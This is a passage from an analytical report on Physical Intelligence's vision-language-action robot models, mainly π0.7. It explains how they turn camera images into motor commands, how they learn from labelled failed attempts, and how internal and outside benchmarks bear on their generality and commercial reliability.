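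Crowding makes it harder for investors to earn a good return, because well-funded rivals compete for the same researchers and customers. If investors price several companies as the likely winner and only one can win, most of those prices are too high, even if robots transform the economy. Crowding doesn't show that the idea is wrong, since investors also crowded into language models, and the companies building them went on to earn large revenues.

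Goldberg worries that a bubble could end in a backlash against the whole field. A backlash would be especially dangerous for a company that plans years of research before it has much revenue, because it may need to raise money again after investors have lost interest.

### Where supporters and skeptics disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

1. **Do the models cope with new tasks and new robots?** Supporters expect a general model to need little extra data for each job. Goldberg expects progress one application at a time, and Brooks thinks cameras leave out much of what a hand needs to know.
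2. **Are the robots reliable enough for paid work?** A robot that succeeds on video may still fail too often, work too slowly or need too much help from people.
3. **Will the profit go to the maker of the model?** It could instead go to robot makers, to the companies that install the robots, or to customers if rival models push prices down.
4. **How much revenue does the price require, and by when?** The answer depends on the return investors want, how long they have to wait and how much more money the company has to raise.

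## How the company's robot models work

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's newest general model in enough detail to trace how a robot carries out one instruction, "fold the shirt", from its cameras to its joints. These details are also relevant to the valuation because they determine what a customer needs to run the model and which recordings the company can learn from.

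### From the camera to the motors

Suppose the shirt is lying on a table in front of a robot with two arms. One camera faces the table and another is on each wrist. Mobile robots have a fourth, facing backwards. The model receives the current image from each camera, up to six earlier ones taken a second apart, and the angle of each of the robot's joints.

The model also needs a prompt. For a long job such as "fold the shirt", a second model of the same design, called the high-level policy, breaks the job into a series of subtasks, like "pick up the left sleeve". A person can supply the subtasks instead.

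All of this goes into the backbone, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The team started from Gemma 3, which Google had trained on text and images. The backbone's vision encoder converts the images into tokens. It compresses each camera's recent frames so that several use no more tokens than one.

A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, then uses the backbone's internal results to produce the movement. Google's RT-2 had no action expert. As Lee explains, RT-2 wrote out a string of eight numbers for the gripper's next position, the arm moved a few inches, and the cycle began again with a new image. π0.7's action expert produces the next 50 steps together, in a group that roboticists call an action chunk. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers per step, so one chunk contains 700 numbers.

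How much time a chunk covers depends on how often the robot takes a new command. Most of the company's robots take 50 a second, but the UR5e, a heavier industrial arm, takes 20:

50 steps ÷ 50 steps per second = 1 second

50 steps ÷ 20 steps per second = 2.5 seconds

The robot normally carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps of a chunk before it switches to one based on newer images. Those steps take 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most robots, and 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on the UR5e. Switching sooner lets the robot react faster if the shirt slips, but switching too often makes it keep changing its plan and move in jerks.

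In the last stage, a simple, conventional controller on the robot moves each joint toward the angle that the chunk specifies. The model can also give positions for the gripper, which conventional software converts into joint angles.

### Turning noise into an action

The action expert produces a chunk by a method called flow matching, which researchers also use to generate images. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, brought it to vision-language-action models. In training, the computer takes an action A that a robot really carried out, draws some random noise ε, and mixes the two:

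noisy action = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The number τ (tau) runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the recorded action. The network receives the noisy action, the value of τ and the camera images, and learns to predict A − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the action. (The π0 paper prints this target the other way round, as ε − A, but its own rule for producing actions only works with A − ε.)

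It is easiest to see with a single number. Let the action be how many centimeters the gripper should move to the right, and suppose that the recorded action is 3, the noise is −1 and τ is 0.25:

noisy action = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0

target = 3 − (−1) = 4

So when the network receives a 0 and a τ of 0.25, it should predict 4, because three quarters of the way from noise to action remains and 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.

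When the robot is working, there is no recorded action to mix in, so the computer starts from fresh noise alone. The network predicts a change, the computer applies a fraction of it, and the process repeats. π0 did this in ten steps, and π0.7 does it in five, each covering a fifth of the predicted change. If the noise is 0.5 and 3 is the only sensible action, a well-trained network predicts a change of 2.5 at every step, and the number goes from 0.5 to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. On the two-armed robot, this happens to all 700 numbers at once.

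### Why averaging fails

This looks like a roundabout way to get a 3. It pays off when there is more than one good answer.

Suppose a mug stands between the gripper and the shirt. Half the people who recorded demonstrations steered the gripper 3 centimeters to the right of it, and the other half steered 3 centimeters to the left. A network that learns to predict the action directly, penalized for squared error, does best on average by predicting 0, the midpoint. That drives the gripper into the mug, which nobody in the recordings did. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) illustrates the same problem with one plan that passes above an obstacle and another that passes below it.

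Flow matching involves averaging too, but only over the recorded actions that could have produced the noisy number the network is looking at. Rearranging the mixing formula shows what a perfectly trained network would predict:

prediction = (average of the actions that fit − current number) ÷ (1 − τ)

This calculation for the mug starts from a noise value of 0.5 and assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

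| τ | Current number | Average of the actions that fit | Prediction | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 2.87 | 3.83 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 4.16 | 2.17 |
| 0.8 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 4.16 | 3.00 |

At the start the number is pure noise, so left and right fit it equally well and the first step goes slightly toward the mug. By τ = 0.4, a value of 0.57 is far more likely to have come from a 3 than from a −3, so the average rises to 2.87. From there the process goes straight to 3. Starting from −0.5 gives the mirror image and ends at −3, and even a start of 0.001 ends at 3. The random starting noise therefore determines which side of the mug the gripper passes on.

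A real network is not perfectly trained, and its 700 numbers must be consistent with one another, so it can still produce a poor compromise. But nothing in its design favors one.

### Shielding the backbone

During training, the computer measures the error in a prediction and works backward through the network, adjusting each parameter that contributed to the error. The action expert starts with random parameters, so at first its errors contain little useful information. If those errors pass into the backbone, they can overwrite some of what it learned from the internet, including what instructions mean.

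π0 seems to have been weak at following instructions. It struggled to do so in a table-clearing test described in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). An alternative version, π0-FAST, wrote its movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. It followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish, because producing the tokens was slow.

The company's solution, which it calls knowledge insulation, combines the two. The action expert can use everything the backbone computes, but the expert's training signal stops at the boundary between them, so its errors never change the backbone. The backbone instead learns about robots by predicting recorded movements as tokens, which it does only in training. When the robot is working, the faster action expert produces the movements. In the table-clearing test, this method produced a model that followed instructions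 well and trained as quickly as π0-FAST.

π0.7 uses the same recipe. A company that wants to sell one model for many jobs needs it, or something like it, because in a messy kitchen the instruction may be the only thing that distinguishes one job from another.

### Moving while the next chunk is computed

On an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk in its simplest form and up to 127 milliseconds with its memory and the generated pictures described below. A robot that takes 50 commands a second needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, so it would miss about six during a 127-millisecond wait. Robots running the company's early models did pause between chunks, which slowed them down and made their movements differ from the recordings the models had learned from.

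One remedy is to start computing the new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the old one, but the new chunk may pass the mug on the other side. The arm jerks if the robot jumps from one plan to the other, and the gripper may hit the mug if the software blends them. Black and colleagues tried blending successive chunks when they built π0 and found that it made the robot perform worse.

While the model computes a new chunk of actions, the robot carries out a few more steps of the old one. Real-time action chunking freezes those steps at the start of the new chunk and has the model fill in the rest so that it continues smoothly, much like filling in a missing piece of a photograph. With a delay of 127 milliseconds, about six steps are frozen.

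In the first version, from June 2025, the software steered the new chunk toward the old one as it removed the noise. It also gave some weight to the old chunk's later steps, with less weight for steps further in the future. In a test with the π0.5 model, a robot lit a match with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and it made the same movements 20% faster than it did with pauses. (Brooks's match example was about touch, but the robot's success suggests that timing is another part of the difficulty.)

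π0.7 uses a later version, which *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) introduced. In training, the model receives the first few steps of the correct chunk and learns to supply the remainder. This adds nothing to the computing time when the robot is working. The drawback is that the model can only take account of the steps that are certain to happen, and the team has to decide in advance which delays to train for. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) proposes letting some of the later steps influence the new chunk again.

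Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 for delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds on most robots and 600 on the UR5e. For customers of the API, the delay includes the trip to a data center and back. Physical Intelligence reported in October 2026 that most of the applications it showed ran this way, and that some had network connection problems.

If the API serves π0.7 as the paper describes it, the slowest setup leaves 240 − 127 = 113 milliseconds for the network. A good office connection can manage that easily, but one on a farm or building site may not. If the connection drops, a robot that requests a new chunk after 25 steps has another 25 left, so at 50 steps a second it runs out of instructions in half a second. Some customers will probably want the model on a computer next to the robot, which would change what Physical Intelligence sells them.

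### From π0 to π0.6

π0 had the same two parts in a smaller form. Its backbone had 3 billion parameters and its action expert 300 million. The team trained it on recordings from seven robot setups doing 68 tasks, along with public data from other laboratories. The robots had different numbers of joints, so every action became a list of 18 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot, with zeros in the places that a simpler one didn't need.

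Black and colleagues first trained the model on a broad collection of recordings of uneven quality, then on clean demonstrations of one job. They used about five hours of demonstrations for the simplest job and 100 or more for the hardest. They kept the uneven recordings because people who demonstrate a task well rarely make mistakes, so a model trained only on their demonstrations doesn't learn how to recover from one. A model trained only on poor demonstrations, however, works slowly and clumsily.

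π0.5 added the subtasks, so that an instruction like "clean the kitchen" could lead to a smaller one like "open the fridge door". π0 had sometimes used subtasks as well, but a separate vision-language model wrote them. π0.6 then brought the larger backbone and action expert that π0.7 builds on. The company also trained a version called π\*0.6 by reinforcement learning, or trial and error.

### Memory

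π0 worked only from the current images. That is enough for picking up a sleeve, but a robot that is cooking can't see from the pan whether it has already added the salt.

Keeping every frame from several cameras for ten minutes would overwhelm the model, so *MEM* (2026), short for multi-scale embodied memory, handles recent and earlier events separately. The part of the system that controls movement receives a short run of recent frames, enough to show that the cloth has just slipped out of the gripper. The high-level policy keeps a summary of earlier events in words, which it rewrites after each stage and uses to choose the next subtask. A sentence such as "the salt is in the pan" takes up far less space than video of the event. Physical Intelligence's website describes the system as suitable for tasks longer than ten minutes.

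π0.7 takes over MEM's method for compressing recent frames. Its high-level policy can also work from a list of the subtasks it has already given. In training, the team left out the earlier frames 30% of the time, so the model can also work without them.

### Learning from failed attempts

The main change in π0.7 is the prompt. Earlier models received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive three labels that describe how well a robot did it:

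- **Speed** is the length of the whole attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. An attempt of 8,000 steps lasts 160 seconds on most of the robots.
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5, which a person assigns.
- **Mistake** records whether the robot did something wrong in that part of the attempt, such as missing a grasp. A person marks this too.

To see why the labels help, suppose the company has 100 recordings of robots picking up a shirt. In 60 of them the gripper grabs the collar, and in the other 40 it closes too early and the cloth slips away. Flow matching reproduces the range of actions in the recordings, which helped with the mug, but here a model without labels would close the gripper too early about 40% of the time.

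Labels let the model learn two different behaviors from the same recordings. The gripper closes early when the prompt includes "mistake: true" and takes hold of the collar when it includes "mistake: false". When the robot is working, its prompt always includes "mistake: false" and a quality of 5. The team sets the speed to a time that only 15% of the recorded attempts beat.

Throwing away the 40 failures would avoid the problem, but it would also lose useful information about how cloth moves when it slips and what the table looks like afterwards. People mark mistakes in each part of an attempt separately, so an attempt in which the robot drops the shirt and then picks it up properly provides one bad example and one good one. The good example starts from a situation that careful demonstrators almost never get into. π0 needed a second phase of training to benefit from such examples without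 becoming clumsy, while π0.7 relies on the prompt to do this.

The team can also strengthen the effect of the labels. During training it sometimes leaves them out, so the finished model can make a prediction with them and another without them. The software then exaggerates the difference. If the model predicts 3 with the labels and 2 without, a strength of 1.3 gives:

3 + 1.3 × (3 − 2) = 4.3

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry. They ranked their recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, both with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could harm a model trained without labels, while models trained with labels kept improving as the collection grew. The comparison is fair because each pair of models learned from the same recordings, but it covers only one task and the company ran the test itself.

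The result matters for the flywheel the founders describe, because robots in laundries and warehouses will produce plenty of mediocre attempts. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the post that introduced the model, says that training on such data would ordinarily risk making the model worse. Labels make the data usable, and π0.7 has already learned from recordings of earlier models at work, including π\*0.6.

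But the data isn't free. Although the computer can measure speed by itself, somebody has to watch the recordings to judge quality and find mistakes. If that person marks a bad grasp as good, the model will learn to copy it. Unless the company can automate this checking, its cost will grow with the number of robots, so Hausman's description of the cost of such data as "basically negative" looks optimistic.

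### Pictures of the next goal

Verbal instructions leave out many of the details a robot needs. "Fold the left sleeve" doesn't specify where to make the fold or at what angle the gripper should grasp the cloth. π0.7 can therefore also receive subgoal images, which show what the front and wrist cameras should see when the subtask is complete.

A separate image generator makes these pictures from the current camera views and the subtask. The team built it from BAGEL, an existing model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on robot recordings and on videos of people doing things with their hands. This gives π0.7 an indirect way to learn from those videos. A video of a person folding a shirt shows what a half-folded shirt looks like, even though it contains no motor commands. The generator can make a picture of the half-folded shirt, and π0.7 only has to produce the movements to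 reach that state.

During training, most of the pictures of the future came from later in the same recording. The team also included some generated pictures, which contain errors that real ones don't, to prepare the model for the pictures it would receive in use. Only a quarter of the training examples included pictures of the future. The model needed fewer of these examples because predicting a movement is much easier with images from before and after it.

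The robot gets a new set of pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, and the robot keeps using the old pictures in the meantime. π0.7 itself needs another H100, so a robot that uses this feature needs at least five data-center chips. It uses the four extra chips only part of the time, so in principle three robots could share them if their subtasks didn't change too often. π0 ran on a single gaming graphics card.

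## Do the models cope with new tasks and new robots?

A company that builds on a general robot model needs it to work in a building, on a job and often on a robot that are new to the model. Ai and colleagues write that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. They report a rate of 60% to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks that a particular robot had never done.

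These figures come from tests that the company ran itself and published in April 2026. Most results are bar charts without numbers, and the team doesn't say how many attempts the robot's scores are based on. Many charts show task progress, the share of checklist points a robot earns, rather than how often it finishes the job. The checklist for loading an air fryer has four points: opening the fryer, picking up a sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. A robot that always stops before the last step makes 75% progress but has a success rate of zero.

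### Following instructions in new homes

In one set of tests, robots were given 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario had a series of three to six instructions, such as to tidy up, open furniture or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed a much higher percentage of the instructions correctly than π0.5 or π0.6.

Customers will care more about how often the robot gets through a whole series. Suppose it follows each instruction correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent:

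three instructions: 0.9³ = 73% of series completed

six instructions: 0.9⁶ = 53% of series completed

A high score per instruction can therefore go with a robot that fails at nearly half of its longer jobs.

The team also tested unusual wording. The older models handled plain requests, such as picking up a spoon, but did worse than π0.7 when told to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". In another test, the robot had to reverse a task it had learned by putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. A model that has only seen dishes go into the dish bin can learn to ignore the instruction and put them there anyway. π0.7 was much better at following the reversed instructions. But when it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of another familiar task, it needed generated pictures of the next goal to do well.

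### Folding shirts on a different robot

Cross-embodiment transfer means doing a task on one kind of robot after learning it from data collected on another. The best-documented example is shirt folding. The company had collected most of its folding data on a small, light two-armed robot, and none on its pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to steer. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with the UR5e arms.

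The shirt started flat on the table. The robot earned a point for each of three folds, if the edges lined up within five inches, and up to three more for how neat the result was. Only a full score of six counted as a success.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators did the same task by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without warming up.

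| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, with generated pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The success rates are almost the same, but the two figures together show that the failures were different. If every success scored 100%, the robot's failed attempts must have averaged 28% progress:

0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 28% = 85.6%

The same calculation gives about 53% for the people's failed attempts. So when the robot failed, it usually failed earlier.

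The comparison is also less precise than the decimals suggest. With 30 human attempts and a success rate of about 80%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. No whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so either the percentage or the number of attempts must be slightly off. The operators were on their first tries and would probably have improved with practice, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a professional.

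The result is still impressive because the robot didn't just copy the movements in the folding data. On the small robot, operators tend to tilt the gripper and pin the cloth against the table. With the UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper onto the cloth from straight above, which suits the arms' size and position better.

Older models managed some easier transfers between robots. All the versions could set a table on a robot that had no data for that task, after learning it from several other kinds of robot. When a task's data came only from the UR5e arms and the models were tested on the smaller robot, π0.5 did badly but π0.6 still did well. π0.7 was clearly ahead of both at putting shirts into a bag with a single UR5e arm, after learning the task from a two-armed robot.

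These tests are less demanding than "new robot" might suggest, because the training data already included the UR5e pair doing other jobs. Only the combination of that robot with that task was new. Every robot in the experiments also had a gripper with two parallel jaws. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the model would perform on a robot it has never controlled, or with the suction cups and specialized grippers that Brooks expects to sell well.

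### Coaching the robot through a new task

In the company's best-known test of a new task, Ai and colleagues first gave π0.7 a single instruction, to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the air fryer and picking up the potato.

Ai and colleagues then used the instructions from these coaching sessions to train the high-level policy, which chooses the subtasks. On all five tasks they tried, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker, the robot then did roughly as well alone as it had with a coach. They didn't have to collect new demonstrations by teleoperation.

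Coaching a robot in words could matter a lot commercially, since an employee who can describe a job is much easier to find than a trained robot operator. But it works only if the model can already carry out each step, because a person can tell the robot to turn a knob but can't explain in words how hard to grip it.

The results also depend on how the task is worded. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a reprinted press article, Shi, one of the researchers, recalls an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving their description of the task, the rate rose to 95%. The model evidently had the skills already, but a customer might have stopped at 5%. A test score for a new task therefore depends partly on how long the testers spent on the wording. In the same article,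 Levine says the model can't make toast if you simply ask for toast, but can if you walk it through the steps.

π0.7 did some shorter tasks from one instruction, without coaching. It pressed down the plunger of a French press, wiped a pair of headphones and spun a desk fan, although the company had not collected data for any of these.

### What "unseen" means

After the air fryer tests, Ai and colleagues searched the training data to find where the model had learned about air fryers. They found two recordings from a home in which a robot handled one, pushing its basket in or moving it along a counter. They also found examples in DROID, a public dataset of recordings from a different kind of robot arm. The model's backbone was probably also trained on pictures and text from the internet that included air fryers.

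The appliance was not completely new, although none of the recorded tasks was the same as loading a sweet potato, and the recordings look quite different from what the robot did in the test. Ai and colleagues say in their paper that with such a large dataset it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or within another task. By "unseen" they mean that they did not deliberately collect data for the task. They excluded the robots' own attempts at these test tasks from the training data, which removes the most obvious way the model could have learned the answers in advance.

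Each test therefore mixed new and familiar things:

| Test | New | Already in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in homes | The rooms and many of the instructions | Other kitchens and bedrooms |
| Shirt folding | Folding with the UR5e arms | Folding on another robot; the UR5e arms on other jobs |
| Air fryer | Loading it with food | Two recordings with an air fryer; public data; similar appliances |
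| Espresso, boxes and laundry | Nothing | The tasks themselves |

The team argues that recombining familiar skills is what a general model should do, and that in practice it makes little difference whether a behavior is truly new. That is fair for a customer whose robot completes the task, but less helpful for predicting how the models will perform elsewhere. A restaurant kitchen has a lot in common with the homes in the company's data, but a workshop that wires electrical cabinets probably has much less, so a success rate of 60% to 80% on household tasks may not carry over to it.

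### One model instead of many

Before π0.7, the company got its best results by training a separate version of a model for each task. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with versions of π\*0.6 trained by trial and error to make espresso, build boxes or fold laundry. π0.7, a single general model, had similar success rates on all of these tasks. It also completed more successful attempts per hour at building boxes and at folding button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item.

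On six more tasks, including peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag, the model did almost as well as fine-tuned versions of π0.6. It did as well as specialist models or better on four tasks that need memory, such as putting each of three mugs on a coffee machine exactly once.

These tasks were all in the training data, so the comparison doesn't test how the model handles new ones. It shows that one model can learn many skills without getting worse at each, so the company wouldn't have to maintain a separate version for every customer. But π0.7 was trained on recordings of the specialists working. When the team trained a version without any recordings of the company's robots running on their own, it did significantly worse on all four of the espresso, box and laundry tests. For a difficult new job, someone may still have to train a specialist first, then add recordings of its work to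 the general model's training data.

### Variety matters more than volume

The laundry comparison described earlier tested a familiar task. To find out what helps with new ones, the team trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions learned from the same amount of data, but the one trained without the most varied data did much worse on short, unseen tasks such as scooping rice.

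This is good evidence for Levine's view that varied work is more valuable than repetition, and it supports the plan to put the models into many different businesses. But an investor can't tell from this result how much variety would be enough. The team measured how much performance fell when they removed one part of the data, which doesn't show that adding another 20% would raise a 70% success rate to 95%.

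### Learning from videos of people

If robots could learn new tasks from recordings of people, the company would need far fewer robot demonstrations. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested this with π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated four tasks, for a total of 14 hours. The team used software to track their hand movements in three dimensions, then trained the model on these movements as if the person were another kind of robot.

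The robot data included something similar to each task, but the new part of the task appeared only in the human recordings. For example, robots had put eggs into cartons, but only the people had sorted them by color. The team made 20 to 40 attempts per experiment.

| Task | What was new | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
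| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is the share of objects put in the right place, and the last is sorting accuracy. A robot that ignores color would sort about half the eggs correctly, so 57% was hardly better than chance. Physical Intelligence's post about the work, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), describes performance as roughly doubling. That fits the spice rack and the dresser but not the other two tasks. With so few attempts, some of the smaller gains could be luck.

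Human recordings helped only the models that had already trained on varied enough robot data. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on increasingly varied robot data. Those with none or a quarter of the variety got no benefit from the human recordings, but those with three quarters or more gained a lot, and data from other kinds of robot increased the gain further. In the better-trained models, the internal representations of human and robot recordings also overlapped more. If this holds on a larger scale, a company with a lot of robot data would get more out of the same human videos than a newcomer, which would help Physical Intelligence keep a lead.

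This only partly answers Goldberg, who doubts that researchers can recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. Unlike people in ordinary video, the people recorded here deliberately repeated each task with their hands in view, and for the spice rack and dresser they recorded in the same rooms where the robot would later work. The team couldn't reliably tell how far a hand was open, so the model learned from robot data alone when to close its gripper. The recordings also didn't show how hard the person was gripping, information that Brooks considers essential.

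Human data also didn't fully replace data from the robot itself. It was nearly as good for the eggs and the dresser, but noticeably worse for clearing a table. On that task, the team also tried about seven and a half hours of demonstrations from a different robot, a UR5 arm. These also helped, but less than demonstrations from the robot being tested. A customer with an unusual machine will probably still need to collect at least some data on it.

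### The Robot Olympics

In December 2025, the company attempted Holson's list of household challenges, a useful test because an outsider chose the tasks. The robots opened and went through a self-closing door, turned a sock inside out, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52% and average task progress of 72%.

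These robots ran a model based on π0.6 that the company had fine-tuned with data for each task, so the result shows how well the model adapts, not how well it works zero-shot (with no training examples of the task). To measure how much the model's earlier robot training contributed, the company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned to control a robot. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

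The difference between 9% and 72% is some of the best evidence that a general robot model saves customers work. The company didn't compare its model with a rival's, so the result doesn't show that customers need this particular one. The company also made a few tasks somewhat easier. For example, the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted a person to hand it over.

By April 2026, π0.7 could do some of these tasks, including the sandwich and the door, nearly as well as the specialists without further fine-tuning. The company had added them to the general model's training data. The business might plausibly work this way, with each new job needing a few hours of data at first and then becoming part of the model that everyone uses. But a 52% average is well below what paid work would require.

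### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have mostly tested π0 and π0.5, whose weights are open. Their tests show how well these earlier models worked outside the company, but low scores are not evidence against the company's claims about π0.7, which is a later and larger model.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing robots on whatever a user might ask. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and surroundings for the same type of robot arm, a Franka. They ran two models one after the other, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. The team collected 612 of these comparisons and, as a check, also ran all seven models on every task, 4,284 attempts in total. The strongest model was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0-FAST fine-tuned on the DROID dataset.

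That is a good result for π0 as a starting point, but all seven models were based on either π0 or PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google. The test did not include products from companies such as Skild AI or Figure. Three of the researchers, Pertsch, Levine and Finn, have also worked on Physical Intelligence's models. The blind comparisons make it harder for these ties to affect the outcome.

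In June, Pertsch (2026) wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organizers had found some evidence of benchmark manipulation and had taken steps to protect the rankings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a newsletter article, explains that some teams volunteered to evaluate models but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team drops the comparisons that are going badly for its own model, the ranking becomes unreliable even though the tests are blind. The leaderboard now marks models with few results.

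#### RoboChallenge

In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead gave every model the same 30 tabletop tasks. The researchers, from the robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, supplied up to 1,000 demonstrations per task for fine-tuning, used four types of robot and ran each task ten times.

| Model | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | A separate version for each task | 42.67% |
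| π0 | A separate version for each task | 28.33% |
| π0.5 | One version for all tasks on a type of robot | 17.67% |
| CogACT (Microsoft) | A separate version for each task | 11.67% |
| π0 | One version for all tasks on a type of robot | 9.00% |

(The detailed results give π0.5 43.7%, a difference of three attempts in 300.)

π0.5 was the best model in the test, but the drop from 43% to 18% is important. The second figure is closer to what a general model promises, since one set of parameters had to handle many jobs. It also had much less to learn from, with about 50 demonstrations per task, so the drop is not purely the cost of being general. College volunteers trained that version, and a more experienced team might have done better.

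Results varied widely by task. The specialized π0.5 stacked bowls and turned on a faucet every time, but never watered a plant or made a sandwich. It also never completed the book-sorting task, though it averaged 60% progress. The models also did very badly when the same view could appear at different stages of a job, because they had no memory, unlike π0.7.

π0.5 did not stay ahead for long. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a listing of benchmark results, put a smaller model called DM0 at 37.3%. The listing gives π0.5 17.67%, its score as a single model for many tasks.

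Yakefu and colleagues also studied how much the tester matters. They had seen the success rate for the same model, task and objects vary from 0% to 100% between runs. When the people who had built a model tested it, they gradually learned which positions it could handle and placed the objects there, which raised the score. To address this, the researchers had testers match a reference photograph.

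There is no evidence that Physical Intelligence's testers did anything similar. But the company's own staff ran its tests and could have done so without meaning to, so an outside result deserves more weight than an equally good internal one.

#### Simulated tests

The open π models have also scored poorly in simulation. In MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark, π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID succeeded 22.7% of the time at tasks that involve opening things, according to Wizwand's *Open on MolmoSpace*. That was the best score among the four models listed in May 2026, and about twice π0's 11%. Another report gives π0.5 a score of 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, perhaps for a different selection of tasks.

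NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard has three groups of simulated tests. π0-FAST, in 18th place, succeeded in 23.3%, 8.8% and 6.4% of its attempts, and the original π0 in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5%. A simulated shirt or drawer never behaves exactly like a real one, so these numbers may understate what the models can do on a real robot. But NVIDIA reports that its ranking of models agrees closely with RoboArena's, which used real robots.

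### Comparing the rivals

Other companies have published percentages that look similar to π0.7's 60% to 80%, but they aren't a reliable basis for ranking the companies. Skild AI's S1 model has a reported success rate of 96% on tasks it had seen and 66% on tasks it hadn't. Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes.

The RoboChallenge results show why that would be a mistake. The specialized π0.5 succeeded 88% of the time on its ten best tasks and 21.5% of the time on the other 20. Its score could therefore have been very different if the testers had picked different tasks, and each of these companies picked the tasks for its own tests.

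The tests also used different robots and differed in what counted as new. An unfamiliar home changes the lighting, furniture and objects, even if the robot has practiced the job elsewhere, while an unseen task in a familiar laboratory changes only the task. Human help also affects the results. In the air fryer experiment, half an hour spent rewording the instructions raised the success rate from 5% to 95%.

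Outsiders evaluated Dream-1, another robot model, so its score doesn't come from a company grading its own work. The score still isn't comparable with the other models' scores, because the models didn't attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

The drop from familiar to new tasks within one company's tests is somewhat more informative, since at least the testers are the same. Skild AI's figures fall by 30 percentage points, and Physical Intelligence's by roughly 10 to 30. Neither company's models do new tasks as well as familiar ones.

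A fair ranking would need every model to attempt the same tasks on the same robots, with testers who don't know which model is running. It would also help to know how well a person does with the same equipment. *RoboDojo* (2026), a July benchmark that uses both simulation and real robots, includes scores for human teleoperators for this reason. With the API, independent researchers no longer have to rely on the versions that Physical Intelligence gave away.

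## Are the robots reliable enough for paid work?

A laundromat or warehouse needs a robot to do a task well all day, at a useful speed, with so little human help that it saves money, while a demonstration video only has to show the robot doing it well once. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's post introducing its model trained by trial and error, it isn't hard to make a robot succeed half the time by training it on demonstrations, but it is very hard to make it succeed every time.

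### How errors compound

Suppose folding a shirt takes 20 steps, and one bad step spoils the shirt:

99% success per step: 0.99²⁰ = 82% of shirts

99.9% success per step: 0.999²⁰ = 98% of shirts

The first robot spoils 18 out of 100 shirts, and the second spoils 2. A short video would not show the difference, because even the first robot gets only one step in 100 wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but real errors are often neither. A robot that puts its gripper in slightly the wrong place creates a situation that wasn't in its training data, where it is more likely to make a bigger mistake. But a robot can try again. If the first robot noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 99.5%, and about 90% of the shirts would turn out well, the same as if it had made half as many mistakes.

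### A laundromat and a warehouse

The most detailed public evidence from real workplaces is in Physical Intelligence's February 2026 post about its "intelligence layer". Two partner companies, Weave and Ultra, wrote the sections about their own robots, which ran versions of π0.6 fine-tuned for their work.

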